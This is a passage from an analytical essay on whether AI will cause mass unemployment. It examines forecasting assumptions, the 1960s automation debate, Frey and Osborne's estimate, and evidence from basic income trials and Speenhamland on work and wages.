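If most of the adjustment comes from hiring, the dismissal claim is evidently right that managers can install labour-saving software without dismissing people, and many seem to be doing so. But the claim then addresses layoffs when it should address reduced hiring. In the call-centre example, a firm that does not replace leavers ends up with the same 50 agents as one that dismisses 50 on the first day. An objection to layoffs does not apply to the first firm, although it also cuts half its jobs.

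It is also harder to say what the manager should have done instead. A profitable company can keep an employee it no longer needs and retrain her for something else. It would be much stranger to ask the company to create a new post with no work attached, and no particular person has lost anything that a court could restore. The Australian tribunal could consider the 45 jobs at the Commonwealth Bank because they already existed, and it could not have done so if the bank had never advertised them.

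Laws on dismissal protect people who already have jobs but don't directly help people looking for their first. Young graduates may now be in a similar position to the New York dockers' sons, who could not join the trade. Swedish law favours longer-serving employees in redundancies, and Meng and Chen note that researchers treat this as another possible reason for young workers' losses there.

Whether people who are not hired become unemployed depends on whether other employers hire them, so the investment claim matters here too. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that American employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4%, from 4.1% in October. The two figures come from different surveys, and the rate can fall when people stop looking for work. Still,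 with unemployment at 4%, most of the people whom offices did not hire have found work elsewhere. This supports the milder form of the investment claim, at least while other employers keep hiring, but it does not show whether those people learn as much in the jobs they found as they would have in the ones they missed.

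## Forecasts of mass unemployment

American unemployment was only 4% in November 2026, so warnings of mass unemployment are about the future. Most start from an estimate of how much work AI could do. To get from that estimate to a number of unemployed people, forecasters need several more assumptions, which they often don't state.

In this example, an economy has 100 million workers and AI becomes able to do half of all the work. The figures below are invented to show the steps.

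| Step | Assumption | Result | Who influences it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical ability | AI can do half of all work | 50 million jobs' worth | Developers and the people who fund them |
| Cost | AI is cheaper for 60% of that work | 30 million | Developers, who set prices, and governments, which tax labour and equipment |
| Adoption | Employers hand over half of it within ten years | 15 million | Managers, unions and regulators |
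| Demand | Lower prices raise sales enough to save a third of the jobs | 10 million jobs lost | Customers, governments and central banks |
| New work | Displaced people take six months to find another job | 500,000 unemployed at any time | Other employers and governments |

Although the forecast starts with half of all work, it predicts that unemployment will rise by half a percentage point. Losing 10 million jobs over ten years means losing 1 million a year, and the number of people out of work at any time is the yearly loss multiplied by the years it takes to find another job. With the same technology, 3 million people would be unemployed if finding another job took three years instead of six months. If half of them never found another job and kept looking, more than 5 million would be unemployed by the end of the decade.

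People make decisions at all five steps, although engineering sets limits at the first. The dismissal claim is about adoption, and the investment claim is about demand and new work. Anyone who predicts 20% unemployment is therefore also predicting what managers, customers and governments will do.

The steps are not independent, though. If AI improves quickly enough, it may also be able to do the new jobs, and people will then take longer to find work. Serious pessimists worry about this. Multiplying reassuring fractions together can therefore mislead as badly as quoting the first number alone.

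### The Triple Revolution and the commission

In March 1964 a group of American academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", their word for computers combined with self-regulating machines. The group, which included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, called itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964); the other two revolutions were in nuclear weapons and civil rights. The committee expected cybernation to bring almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. Since most people depended on jobs for the money to buy things, it argued, the economy would be unable to sell what it could make. It asked the government to guarantee every individual and family "an adequate income as a matter of right".

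The committee's evidence looked strong at the time. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, while unemployment had stayed at 5.5% or above. The committee estimated that 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count. It credited private industry with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, and it expected no significant private job creation to follow. It also proposed spending $2 billion a year on public works, at an estimated 150,000 to 200,000 jobs per $1 billion. That would have employed at most a twentieth of the 8 million, so most of the others would have had to rely on the guaranteed income or on the committee's plans for schools and housing.

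Congress shared the worry and set up a commission that August, with members from business, unions and universities. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It reasoned that unemployment rises when

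output growth < productivity growth + labour force growth − yearly fall in working hours.

Between 1953 and 1960, American output grew by 2.4% a year, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. Output then grew by about 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. The commission wrote that any future rise in unemployment would be "the fault of public policy, not the fault of technological change", a view close to the strict investment claim.

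Its best evidence was that after Congress cut taxes in early 1964, unemployment fell more among the least educated than among college graduates. During 1965, the rate fell from 7.6% to 5.9% for people with eight years of schooling or less, and from 1.5% to 1.4% for college graduates. The Ad Hoc Committee had argued that machines were gaining skills faster than many people could. If that were true, the extra spending should have helped graduates and left the less educated behind.

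The commission wanted the government to bring unemployment down to 3.5% by the beginning of 1967. It recommended 500,000 public service jobs, at a cost of about $2 billion, for people whom employers still did not hire. It also asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income is below a set level. Versions of this would have cost from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year. The two groups disagreed about machines, but both recommended some kind of income floor. The commission wanted one because some people could not work and the country could now afford it.

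Events supported the commission's view. According to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014), unemployment was 3.8% when the commission reported and averaged 3.5% in 1969. Private employers added nearly 10 million jobs between 1964 and 1969. The tax cut was not the only cause, because the Vietnam War also raised spending and took young men out of the job market. But wartime spending would not have created so many jobs if machines had already been able to do the work.

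Proposals for a guaranteed income continued after the fear of automation faded. As *The Heineman Commission Proposal* describes, another presidential commission proposed a universal negative income tax in November 1969. President Nixon's version passed the House of Representatives by 88 votes in 1970, according to Remapping Debate's *Guaranteed income's moment in the sun*, but failed in the Senate. Congress paid for several hundred thousand temporary public jobs in the 1970s but never established a permanent job guarantee.

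### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The best-known modern estimate comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. Together with a group of other researchers, they first labelled 70 occupations by hand, marking each one 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.

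They then used a US government database that scores occupations on the abilities they require, picking nine measures of abilities that were hard for computers, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. Frey and Osborne trained a statistical model to predict the 70 labels from these scores, then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They classed those above 70% as high risk. These occupations employed 47% of American workers, or about 65 million people.

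To check the model, the researchers trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the rest. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. This shows that the researchers had labelled occupations consistently, but not that their labels were right, because nobody had automated these occupations yet.

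The model's results sometimes contradicted the researchers' own labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points out that the researchers labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94% chance of automation. Frey and Osborne had hoped the model would correct mistaken labels, but here it seems to have introduced a mistake. The United States had more than 2 million servers, so this one change accounts for about 1.6 percentage points of the 47% estimate.

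Even if every probability were right, the 47% would belong in the first row of the table above, because Frey and Osborne estimated the share of jobs that computers could replace, not future unemployment. They said they were making no attempt to forecast how the mix of occupations would change, and described the jobs as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

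Later researchers got much lower figures by looking at what individual workers do. In a 2016 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey that asked people about their own tasks, and estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but most of these clerks also work in groups or deal with people face to face. The OECD study still relied on Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so the drop from 47% to 9% came from counting differently, not from new knowledge about machines. Other estimates were higher. *Don't Fear the Robots* (2018) cites one from the consultancy McKinsey that a third of American workers would be displaced, which was McKinsey's fast-adoption scenario for 2030.

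McGaughey ridiculed such forecasts with a study of his own, which he says at least has evidence. He scored the occupations of 25 characters from Chaucer's *The Canterbury Tales*, written in about 1387, giving 1 point if the occupation still exists, half a point if it partly exists and 0 if it has gone. The cook and the physician score 1, the friar scores a half, and the knight and the miller score 0. The total is 13.5 out of 25, so by this measure 46% of the jobs have disappeared in around 630 years.

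The joke works because hand-labelling is a matter of opinion, however good the statistics that follow. It also illustrates that occupations can disappear for reasons other than machines. The pardoner, who sold forgiveness for sins, lost his trade to the Reformation. Eight of these occupations have disappeared, but most people still have jobs.

McGaughey is less fair about the date. In his LSE post he quoted and mocked Frey and Osborne's "perhaps a decade or two", but in his later article he left those words out and called the forecast unfalsifiable. Their rough date falls between 2023 and 2033, though people could still argue about what "potentially" automatable means. He does acknowledge in the post that Frey and Osborne had distanced themselves from talk of an unemployment "apocalypse", and he blames the consultancies more than them because consultancies sell advice to companies making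 people redundant.

Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has proved less accurate than their estimate of the total jobs at risk. They expected creative, scientific and social work to be safest, and found that the risk fell as pay and education rose. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues assessed language models and found that better-paid occupations were generally more exposed to them. Frey and Osborne also rated mathematicians as safer than waiters, with about a 5% probability of automation, but few people today would expect AI to replace waiters first.

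### What forecasters expect now

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Reaching 10% by May 2030 would require about 10 million more unemployed Americans than in November 2026. His June 2026 essay makes a more cautious claim, that there is a "decent possibility" of lasting job loss, which is harder to test. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most tasks in office professions such as law and accounting within 12 to 18 months. Because his forecast is about tasks, it could come true by August 2027 without any rise in unemployment.

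Economists mostly forecast far smaller effects. In August 2025 Goldman Sachs estimated that wide adoption of AI would displace 6% to 7% of American workers and raise unemployment by about half a percentage point during the transition. If the losses were spread evenly over ten years, those figures imply that displaced workers would spend about nine months out of work. Nine months might be reasonable if only one industry were cutting jobs, but it is optimistic if most offices are cutting jobs at once.

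In 2024 Daron Acemoglu worked through the first three steps explicitly. He took an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy and assumed that using it would be profitable for 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. The 23% came from a study of computer vision. AI has since become much cheaper and more capable, so 4.6% is probably too low.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do work better and more cheaply than people. They told the researchers to consider only what would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Collectively, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but they put the same chance for every occupation at 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that the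 answers depend more on the question's wording than on knowledge of the subject. In a survey a year earlier, the date for every task was 2060.

Past forecasts have tended to put job losses too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years. Ten years later hospitals still employ radiologists, partly because they do more than read scans and partly because doctors order more scans than they used to. In its *2020 Final Report*, an MIT group studying the future of work found that developers had repeatedly pushed back their deadlines and that automation had not upended the job market.

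Forecasts of what AI can do, by contrast, have often been too late, especially for work done on a computer. McGaughey mocks a 2016 survey, also led by Grace, in which 352 researchers expected AI to write a bestselling book by 2049. They also expected it to write high-school essays by 2026, which ChatGPT could do in 2022, and to do original mathematical research in around 2060. By 2026 AI systems were solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The late arrival of job losses therefore doesn't show that the technology is also behind schedule.

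### McGaughey's limit on AI

McGaughey's second reason for dismissing these forecasts was that computers were unlikely to acquire human cognitive abilities. He argued in 2021 that technology would therefore go on assisting the human mind instead of replacing it. He wrote that deep learning still struggled with language, and that people were still proving they were not robots by picking out traffic lights in photographs. He also argued that "Doing is not understanding", so a computer could follow rules but not interpret them.

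Advances in AI have made the practical part of this argument outdated. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich built a program that solved all the Google picture puzzles they gave it. Language, which McGaughey gave as a weakness, is what current AI systems handle best. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had volunteers exchange messages with a person and a language model at the same time. When the model was GPT-4.5 with instructions to act like a person, the volunteers took it for the human 73% of the time. By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

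Whether any of this is real understanding has little bearing on employment, though he could reply, perhaps correctly, that it is not. The philosophical argument was already irrelevant to employment in 2021. The call centre's clients pay for correct answers to questions about bills, and they will not pay extra for a self-aware agent.

McGaughey relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later view that the meaning of a word is its use, but this view may not support his conclusion. Language models learn from an enormous record of how people use words, so on this view they ought to pick up a good deal of meaning. Wittgenstein meant use within a shared human life, which a model does not have, but that is no reason to expect a model to draft contracts badly.

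Much of McGaughey's case does not depend on this argument. Even without it, redundancy is different from unemployment, governments can keep people in work through large shocks, and forecasters have commercial motives. His concern about who owns the machines matters more if they become more capable.

But he does have to assume some limit on AI when he says that demobilisation was a far greater challenge than "any credible prediction about the effect of automation". When he considered which jobs were at risk, he looked at drivers, who made up about 4% of the British workforce in 2016, or just under 1.3 million people. That made sense when driverless cars were the main worry, but office work employs many times that number. The soldiers of 1945 also came home to jobs that only people could do. If AI has no such limit, his strict investment claim depends on people always being able to do something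 that employers cannot buy more cheaply from a machine, which is not the case in models of full automation.

McGaughey begins his historical chapter by saying, "We cannot know the future." This is a fair criticism of forecasts of 47% or 20%, and it applies equally to his own forecast about AI.

### Why earlier false alarms do not settle the question

Conversable Economist makes the best case for relying on the historical record. New technology is always different from what came before, yet people who worry about AI usually dismiss the 1960s because today's technology is different. What matters is how the economy adjusts, and the American economy has been adjusting for many decades, with a good deal of disruption but no steady rise in unemployment.

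This is a good reason to distrust anyone who announces the end of work within two years. It is weaker evidence that mass unemployment will never happen, because past machines left people other work to move into, and AI may not.

Wassily Leontief made this objection using horses in his 1966 review of the commission's report for the New York Review of Books, long before his 1983 remark about them. He imagined a national commission on the employment of horses meeting in 1907. Its staff would have found that the number of working horses had risen for as long as anyone could remember, and that each horse was eating more oats and working fewer hours. They would have calculated how much extra demand was needed to keep the growing herd employed. Ten years later, farm output per horse would have been rising fast because farms were producing more with fewer horses, and no amount of deficit spending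 could have saved the remaining jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee later joked that economists of the time might have accused worried observers of a "lump of equine labor fallacy".

Leontief thought the commission was wrong to treat technological unemployment as a shortage of spending. He saw it as a conflict over income between workers and owners of capital.

The commission claimed less than its admirers now do. Congress had asked it about the next ten years, and its chairman wrote that it had not tried to deal with the distant future. Its forecast for 1966 to 1976 was right, but it offered no opinion on whether the computer would eventually prove more revolutionary than electric power, because it thought nobody could know.

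There have also been too few alarms to support much confidence. Suppose there have been five great scares about machines since 1800, all of them false. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, gives the chance that the next one is true as

(0 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2) = 1/7,

or about 14%. The rule assumes that each scare is much like the others, which is doubtful when the machines differ so much. But even someone who ignored everything about AI except this record would have no grounds for treating the risk as negligible.

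The commission's figures for 1965 suggest that a better test is who gets rehired after a slump. If unemployment rises in the next few years, governments will probably cut taxes or interest rates, as they usually do in a slump. If the accountants and programmers who lost their jobs are then rehired along with everyone else, the problem was mostly a lack of spending. If they stay unemployed after spending has recovered and other workers are scarce, technology is a much more likely cause.

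## What basic income trials and natural experiments show

The Triple Revolution committee and the commission that disagreed with it both wanted some kind of income floor, and researchers have been testing versions of one since. Between 1968 and 1980 the US government ran four experiments with a negative income tax. Their results are hard to trust because many families dropped out and others under-reported their earnings. More recent trials have better records, and most pay people the same amount whatever they earn, which is closer to a basic income.

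### Whether people stop working

These are the main trials, together with Alaska's annual dividend, which the state pays from a fund it built up with oil money.

| | Payment | Recipients | Length | Compared with | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $1,000 a month | 1,000 adults on low incomes | 3 years | 2,000 similar adults paid $50 a month | 3.9 points fewer in work, 1–2 fewer hours a week |
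| Germany | €1,200 a month | 107 adults living alone | 3 years | 1,580 similar adults | No change in employment, perhaps 1.3 fewer hours a week |
| Finland | €560 a month in place of benefits | 2,000 unemployed people | 2 years | Others on the same benefits | No clear change in days worked in the first year |
| Kenya | About $23 a month | Every adult in 44 villages | 12 years | 100 villages without payments | No clear change in total hours after about two years |
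| Alaska | Usually $1,000–$2,000 a year | Nearly every resident | Since 1982 | A weighted average of other states | No change in employment, part-time work up 1.8 points |

The American trial is the most informative about rich countries, because it was large and the payments were generous. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund, ran the study in Texas and Illinois from November 2020 to October 2023. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900, so the payments of $1,000 a month raised it by roughly 40%. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. Recipients spent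 most of the time they gained on leisure.

The estimated fall in employment was 2.2 percentage points based on recipients' survey answers and 6.6 points based on employers' reports to the state. The 3.9-point figure in the table combines the two. Employers' reports leave out freelance and gig work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into it. Trials that rely only on surveys may therefore understate how much people cut back on work.

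This trial also tests Scott Santens's argument that a secure income would help displaced workers into better jobs, new businesses or retraining. Recipients spent longer between jobs, about 8.6 months instead of 7.8, but the jobs they found were no better. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about working conditions and could rule out even small improvements. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but no more likely to have started one, and only the youngest showed any sign of studying more. Three years may be too short for some of these benefits to appear, and the results may not apply to laid-off professionals, such as accountants, who have savings and a degree. Still, this trial is the best available test of Santens's argument, and it provides little support for it.

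In Germany, *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same employment rate among people who received the money and people who did not. With only 107 recipients, however, the study could not rule out a fall of up to five percentage points, so its result is compatible with the American one. The estimated reduction in hours was nearly the same in both countries, although the German reduction could easily be due to chance. The German participants lived alone and few were out of work when the trial began, whereas only 58% of the Americans had a job at the start and more than half had children at home.

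In Finland's trial, the government randomly chose 2,000 people on basic unemployment benefits and replaced those benefits with an unconditional payment of the same size. They no longer had to look for work to receive the money. They also kept it if they found a job, so they gained much more from working than before. If benefit rules were the main thing keeping these people unemployed, many of them should have found jobs.

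Verho, Kanninen and Hämäläinen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, conclude that Finland's basic income trial had "minor employment effects at best". VATT Institute for Economic Research's *The Finnish basic income experiment failed to produce any sizable short-term employment effects* adds that the trial improved work incentives by more than any realistic national policy could. Recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group in the second year, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules on unemployment benefits, mostly affecting people outside the trial, so the basic income may not explain the difference. The Finnish result counts against both the expectation that basic income would get the unemployed into work and the belief that people would stop looking for jobs once nobody made them.

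In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages $0.75 a day for 12 years. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, surveyed the villages about two years after payments began. (Two of these researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.) The average household worked 62 hours a year more than the roughly 2,750 worked in villages without payments, but the difference was not statistically significant. People did spend about 100 fewer hours a year working for wages and about 100 more running small businesses, mostly shops. There is little reason to expect the same shift in Chicago, where a lack of $500 less often stops someone from opening a shop.

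Alaska is the only one of these places that has paid nearly everyone for decades. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared it with a weighted average of other states, chosen to resemble Alaska before the dividend began. They found that employment did not change, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, according to Bernhard and colleagues. Jones and Marinescu think that some Alaskans worked less, but that residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more people. Trials that pay a few thousand people in a large city cannot detect this offsetting effect. The dividend is also small. In most years, it has been less than a fifth of what OpenResearch paid.

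American cities and charities have run many smaller trials. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published employment results, the share of recipients in work rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. Many of these trials were too small to give a precise result on their own. If a city pays 125 people and compares them with 125 others, and about 60% of each group would have a job anyway, chance alone can produce a gap of 12 points in either direction. Most also paid less than OpenResearch's larger trial, or for a shorter time, so that trial is a better guide to the effects of a payment people could nearly live on.

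The largest fall in work occurred during Mincome, a guaranteed income scheme that the Canadian and Manitoban governments ran from 1975 to 1978. Every resident of the town of Dauphin was eligible, and a family of four with no other income could receive about $19,500 a year in recent money. *Basic Income in a Small Town* (Calnitsky and Latner, 2014) found that the share of people in the labour market fell by 11.3 percentage points, mainly among the young and in households with a single head. People who explained why they had stopped working mostly mentioned caring for relatives, illness, education or a lack of steady jobs.

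The effect was larger partly because Mincome withdrew 50 cents of the payment for every dollar a family earned, so it was not a basic income in BIEN's sense. This reduced the reward for working as well as the need to. But Calnitsky and Latner also attribute nearly 30% of the fall, or about three points, to living in a town where everyone else was eligible. It is easier to leave a job when your friends are at home too. Recipients in the American, German and Finnish trials lived among people who were not being paid, so those trials would not have captured this effect.

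Together, these results suggest that a payment of about $1,000 a month would reduce work modestly. Whether that matters depends on how many jobs there are. If an agent leaves the call centre while the firm is still hiring, the firm has to replace her. If the firm is about to halve its staff, her departure may save a colleague's job.

### Who gains from a wage top-up

Trade unionists and socialists have often worried that employers would pay people less if the state gave them a basic income. Others expect the opposite, and *Basic Income and the Labour Market* (Green, 2023) lists stronger bargaining by workers among the main effects people hope for. Either could happen, depending largely on whether people must have a job to receive the money.

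Suppose a cleaner will take a job only if it leaves her at least £80 a day better off than staying at home, and employers pay £80. The government then gives £20 a day to everyone with a job. She would now accept £60 from an employer, because the government makes up the rest. Her wage may not fall that far, or at all, since employers compete for cleaners. But the top-up also attracts other people into cleaning, which makes it easier for employers to pay less.

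If she receives the £20 whether or not she works, a £60 job would leave her only £60 better off than staying at home, so she would refuse it. She may hold out for more than £80, because she needs the money less. A payment tied to having a job makes a bad job easier to accept, and an unconditional payment has the opposite effect.

Jobs people like are an exception. A musician who would love to teach children for £40 a day may be unable to live on that, and a basic income could let her take the job. Bernhard and colleagues show in a formal model that a basic income could raise or lower pay, because people with more money care less about wages and more about the rest of the job. On this reasoning, pay would tend to rise for cleaning and might fall for teaching the violin.

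The American earned income tax credit, the best-known payment tied to having a job, pays low earners with children up to about $8,000 a year and gives nothing to people with no earnings. In *Is the EITC as Good as an NIT?* (2010), the economist Jesse Rothstein estimated how much of this money reaches employers through lower wages. In his preferred calculation, each dollar spent on the credit raises workers' after-tax incomes by only 73 cents. The credit draws more single mothers into work, which lowers wages, including those of low-paid workers who do not qualify for it. A dollar spent on a negative income tax raises workers' incomes by $1.39, because some people leave their jobs and employers have to pay the remaining workers more.

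These figures are simulations, and they depend on how strongly people and employers respond to wages. In an earlier draft, Rothstein estimated that employers gained 72 cents of each dollar, leaving workers with a net gain of 28 cents. Andrew Leigh studied actual pay in states that added their own supplements to the credit and found in 2010 that making it 10% more generous was associated with a 5% fall in the wages of people who had not finished high school. Henrik Kleven, however, has questioned whether the credit drew many people into work. If it did not, it probably did not lower wages much. A minimum wage also limits how much employers can take. It is fairly safe to conclude that employers get some of the money, but nobody knows how much.

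### Employers in Dauphin

Dauphin is the best place to look for the effect of an unconditional payment on wages, because employers there hired from a workforce in which everyone was eligible for one. In 1971, Manitoba's premier, Ed Schreyer, wondered whether employers under such a scheme would "hold back on wage increases". Researchers surveyed every business in Dauphin and seven other towns before and during the experiment, but the money for analysis ran out and the survey responses remained on paper in an archive.

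The sociologist David Calnitsky digitised the survey data decades later. In *When Poverty Disappears*, Calnitsky (2016) reports that the wages offered by Dauphin's firms rose considerably, while those in the other towns hardly changed. One would expect this if people had become choosier about jobs, and it fits the fall in the number of people looking for work. In *The employer response to the guaranteed annual income*, Calnitsky (2020) compares the idea that a guaranteed income subsidises employers with the idea that it tightens the labour market, and the survey supports the second.

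The evidence still comes from only one town. If a large employer happened to open in Dauphin in those years, wages would have risen there and not elsewhere. The payments also brought money into the town, and firms with more customers may have raised pay to attract staff, even if workers had not become choosier about jobs. Calnitsky says openly that he is a Marxist who became interested in basic income because it lets people refuse to work for a capitalist. His politics are no reason to doubt the survey, but results from a second town would help.

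The other trials in rich countries do not settle the matter. German recipients said they would need about €2,420 a month after tax to accept a new job, compared with about €2,500 in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also no more likely to change jobs. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that recipients, not their employers, kept the benefit of the money. But with only 107 recipients in a country of more than 80 million, an employer would rarely know that it employed one, so it had little opportunity to pay them less. Recipients were also too few to make employers raise advertised wages by refusing bad jobs.

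In the Kenyan villages every adult was promised the money, and wages rose there too. Banerjee and colleagues think this was mainly because local businesses wanted more workers, and to a lesser extent because people left wage work to run their own shops. So at least in Kenya, wages rose more because of extra spending than because workers could turn down jobs.

In 1970 the Canadian Chamber of Commerce told the Senate that it opposed universal payments to everyone below the poverty line, though it was more favourable to a selective supplement that would replace existing welfare programmes. By 1974 it feared that a guaranteed income for everybody would make people reject the work ethic. Calnitsky argues that business groups supported plans with small payments or work requirements and opposed plans that gave people a real alternative to a job. If they had expected a basic income to subsidise their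 wage bills, they should have been keener on it. Kalecki had made a similar argument about full employment, which he thought business leaders opposed because it weakened the threat of dismissal. A simpler explanation is that companies expected to pay higher taxes for a generous scheme, and both motives may have played a part.

### What happened after Speenhamland

People who think a basic income would lower wages often cite Speenhamland. In 1795 Britain was at war with France, the harvest had been poor, and many farm labourers could no longer afford bread. On 6 May, Berkshire's magistrates met at an inn in Speenhamland, near Newbury, to consider fixing a minimum wage. They decided against it, but urged farmers to pay more and published a scale of support that parishes would fund from the poor rate, a local property tax.

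The scale depended on the price of a gallon loaf, which weighed nearly nine pounds, and on the size of the family. When the loaf cost a shilling (12 pence), a man was to have 3 shillings a week for himself and 1s 6d for his wife and for each child. Each extra penny on the loaf added 3d for him and 1d for each of the others. In pence,

weekly minimum = 36 + 3*r* + *n*(18 + *r*),

where *r* is the number of pence by which the loaf exceeds a shilling and *n* is the number of dependants. With the loaf at 1s 4d, a man with a wife and two children was to have 114 pence, or 9s 6d. If he earned less than that, the parish made up the difference.

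The danger is clear if his employer cuts his wage from 8 shillings to 7. The last column shows what would happen if he received a fixed payment instead.

| Wage | Parish supplement | Family income | Family income with a fixed payment of 1s 6d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8s | 1s 6d | 9s 6d | 9s 6d |
| 7s | 2s 6d | 9s 6d | 8s 6d |

The labourer has no reason to resist the wage cut, because the parish supplement replaces every penny. The farmer saves a shilling a week and pays part of it back through the poor rate, which shopkeepers and farmers who employ nobody also pay.

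In 1834 a royal commission blamed such allowances for low wages, idleness and large families, and Parliament responded with a law that pushed poor people who needed help towards the workhouse. The historian Eric Hobsbawm, though a critic of the workhouse, also held that the system had depressed wages, and McGaughey says the same. The argument was still in use in 1969, when an aide who opposed President Nixon's guaranteed income plan circulated a memorandum about Speenhamland that quoted the economic historian Karl Polanyi at length.

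Later scholars found that much of the story was wrong. In 1963 the economist Mark Blaug argued that the allowances were more a response to low wages and winter unemployment than a cause of them. He then examined parishes' answers to the royal commission, which the commissioners had barely analysed, and found that by 1832 most parishes had stopped topping up wages, even in the south. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (2003), by the sociologists Fred Block and Margaret Somers, added that many places had used bread scales mainly in emergencies, such as the bad harvests of 1795 and 1800. It attributed rural poverty after 1815 largely to falling grain prices, which a return to the gold standard made worse, and to the loss of home industries such as spinning.

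If allowances had held the rural economy back, cutting them after 1834 should have helped. Gregory Clark and Marianne Page compared parishes where the new law made a large difference with those where it made little. They found no sign of the economic gains the reformers had promised.

Employers may still have gained from poor relief. George Boyer argued in 1990 that grain farmers, who needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, used the poor rate to keep labourers in the village through the months when they had no work for them. Those farmers dominated the parish meetings that set relief, and other ratepayers shared the cost. This subsidized employers, though more through unemployment pay than through wages. In a parish where farmers did top up wages, the arithmetic in the table would still apply.

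It would not apply to a basic income, because under one, a worker who lost a shilling in wages would be a shilling poorer. A labourer in 1795 also could not easily use parish money to refuse a bad job, because the magistrates intended their scale for the "poor and industrious", local farmers often decided who deserved help, and a man who moved away could lose his right to it. New York's dockers also had a guarantee that shrank as they earned more, but their employers paid for it and a strong union set their wages.

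Means-testing alone does not determine whether a benefit lowers wages, though. Mincome was also means-tested, and wages in Dauphin rose. Its payments fell by 50 cents, rather than a full dollar, for each extra dollar earned, and nobody had to work to qualify. Speenhamland is a better warning about modern benefits for people in low-paid jobs, such as Britain's Universal Credit, which replaces 55p of every pound a worker loses in take-home pay and can require her to look for better-paid work or longer hours.

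### Effects that only a permanent national scheme would have

A trial that pays people for three years is weak evidence of how they would behave if the money never stopped. Some will keep a job they dislike because they expect to need it later, and others may take time off because this is their only chance. A partial comparison is possible in Kenya, where GiveDirectly promised some villages payments for 12 years and paid people in 80 others the same daily amount for only two. By the time of the survey, both groups had received about the same total, but villages with the 12-year promise had gained about ten businesses each, and the others between three and four. That gap could be due to chance. Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless warn against using short pilots to predict the effects of long-term policies.

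The money in these trials also came from outside, usually from donors, whereas a national scheme would have to raise it from the people who receive it. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national output, before any savings on other benefits.

Suppose a government pays everyone £30 a day and funds it with a 30% tax on earnings that average £100. An average earner gets £30 and pays £30, so she has no extra income that would let her work less. But she now keeps only 70p of each extra pound she earns, which gives her a reason to work less that no trial has tested. In a trial, she would have received the £30 without paying the tax. Trial results are therefore a much better guide to how a basic income would affect the people who gain most from it than to how it would affect the people who pay for it. Alaska's dividend doesn't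 provide the missing evidence, because it comes from a fund built with oil revenue, not from a tax on earnings.

The effect on prices is also uncertain. An earlier study in the same part of Kenya, which Banerjee and colleagues cite, found that one-off payments worth 15% of the local economy raised consumer prices by only 0.1%. But villages can buy more maize and soap from the next town, and a whole country has less room to do this. Nobody can bring in land from elsewhere. In the villages with 12-year payments, households valued their farmland about a fifth higher than in villages without them, although they had bought little extra land. Some of the difference reflected improvements to the land. If rents in a crowded city rose in the same way, landlords would collect part of the basic income.

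No trial has run long enough or covered a large enough area to show how a basic income would change companies' investment. If it made cleaners more expensive to hire, some firms would improve the job and others would buy cleaning machines. In the layoff-trap model, higher wages change how much firms automate, but the payment itself does not. Dauphin's employers had only three years to adjust, and the machines available to them in the 1970s could replace far less office work than AI can now.

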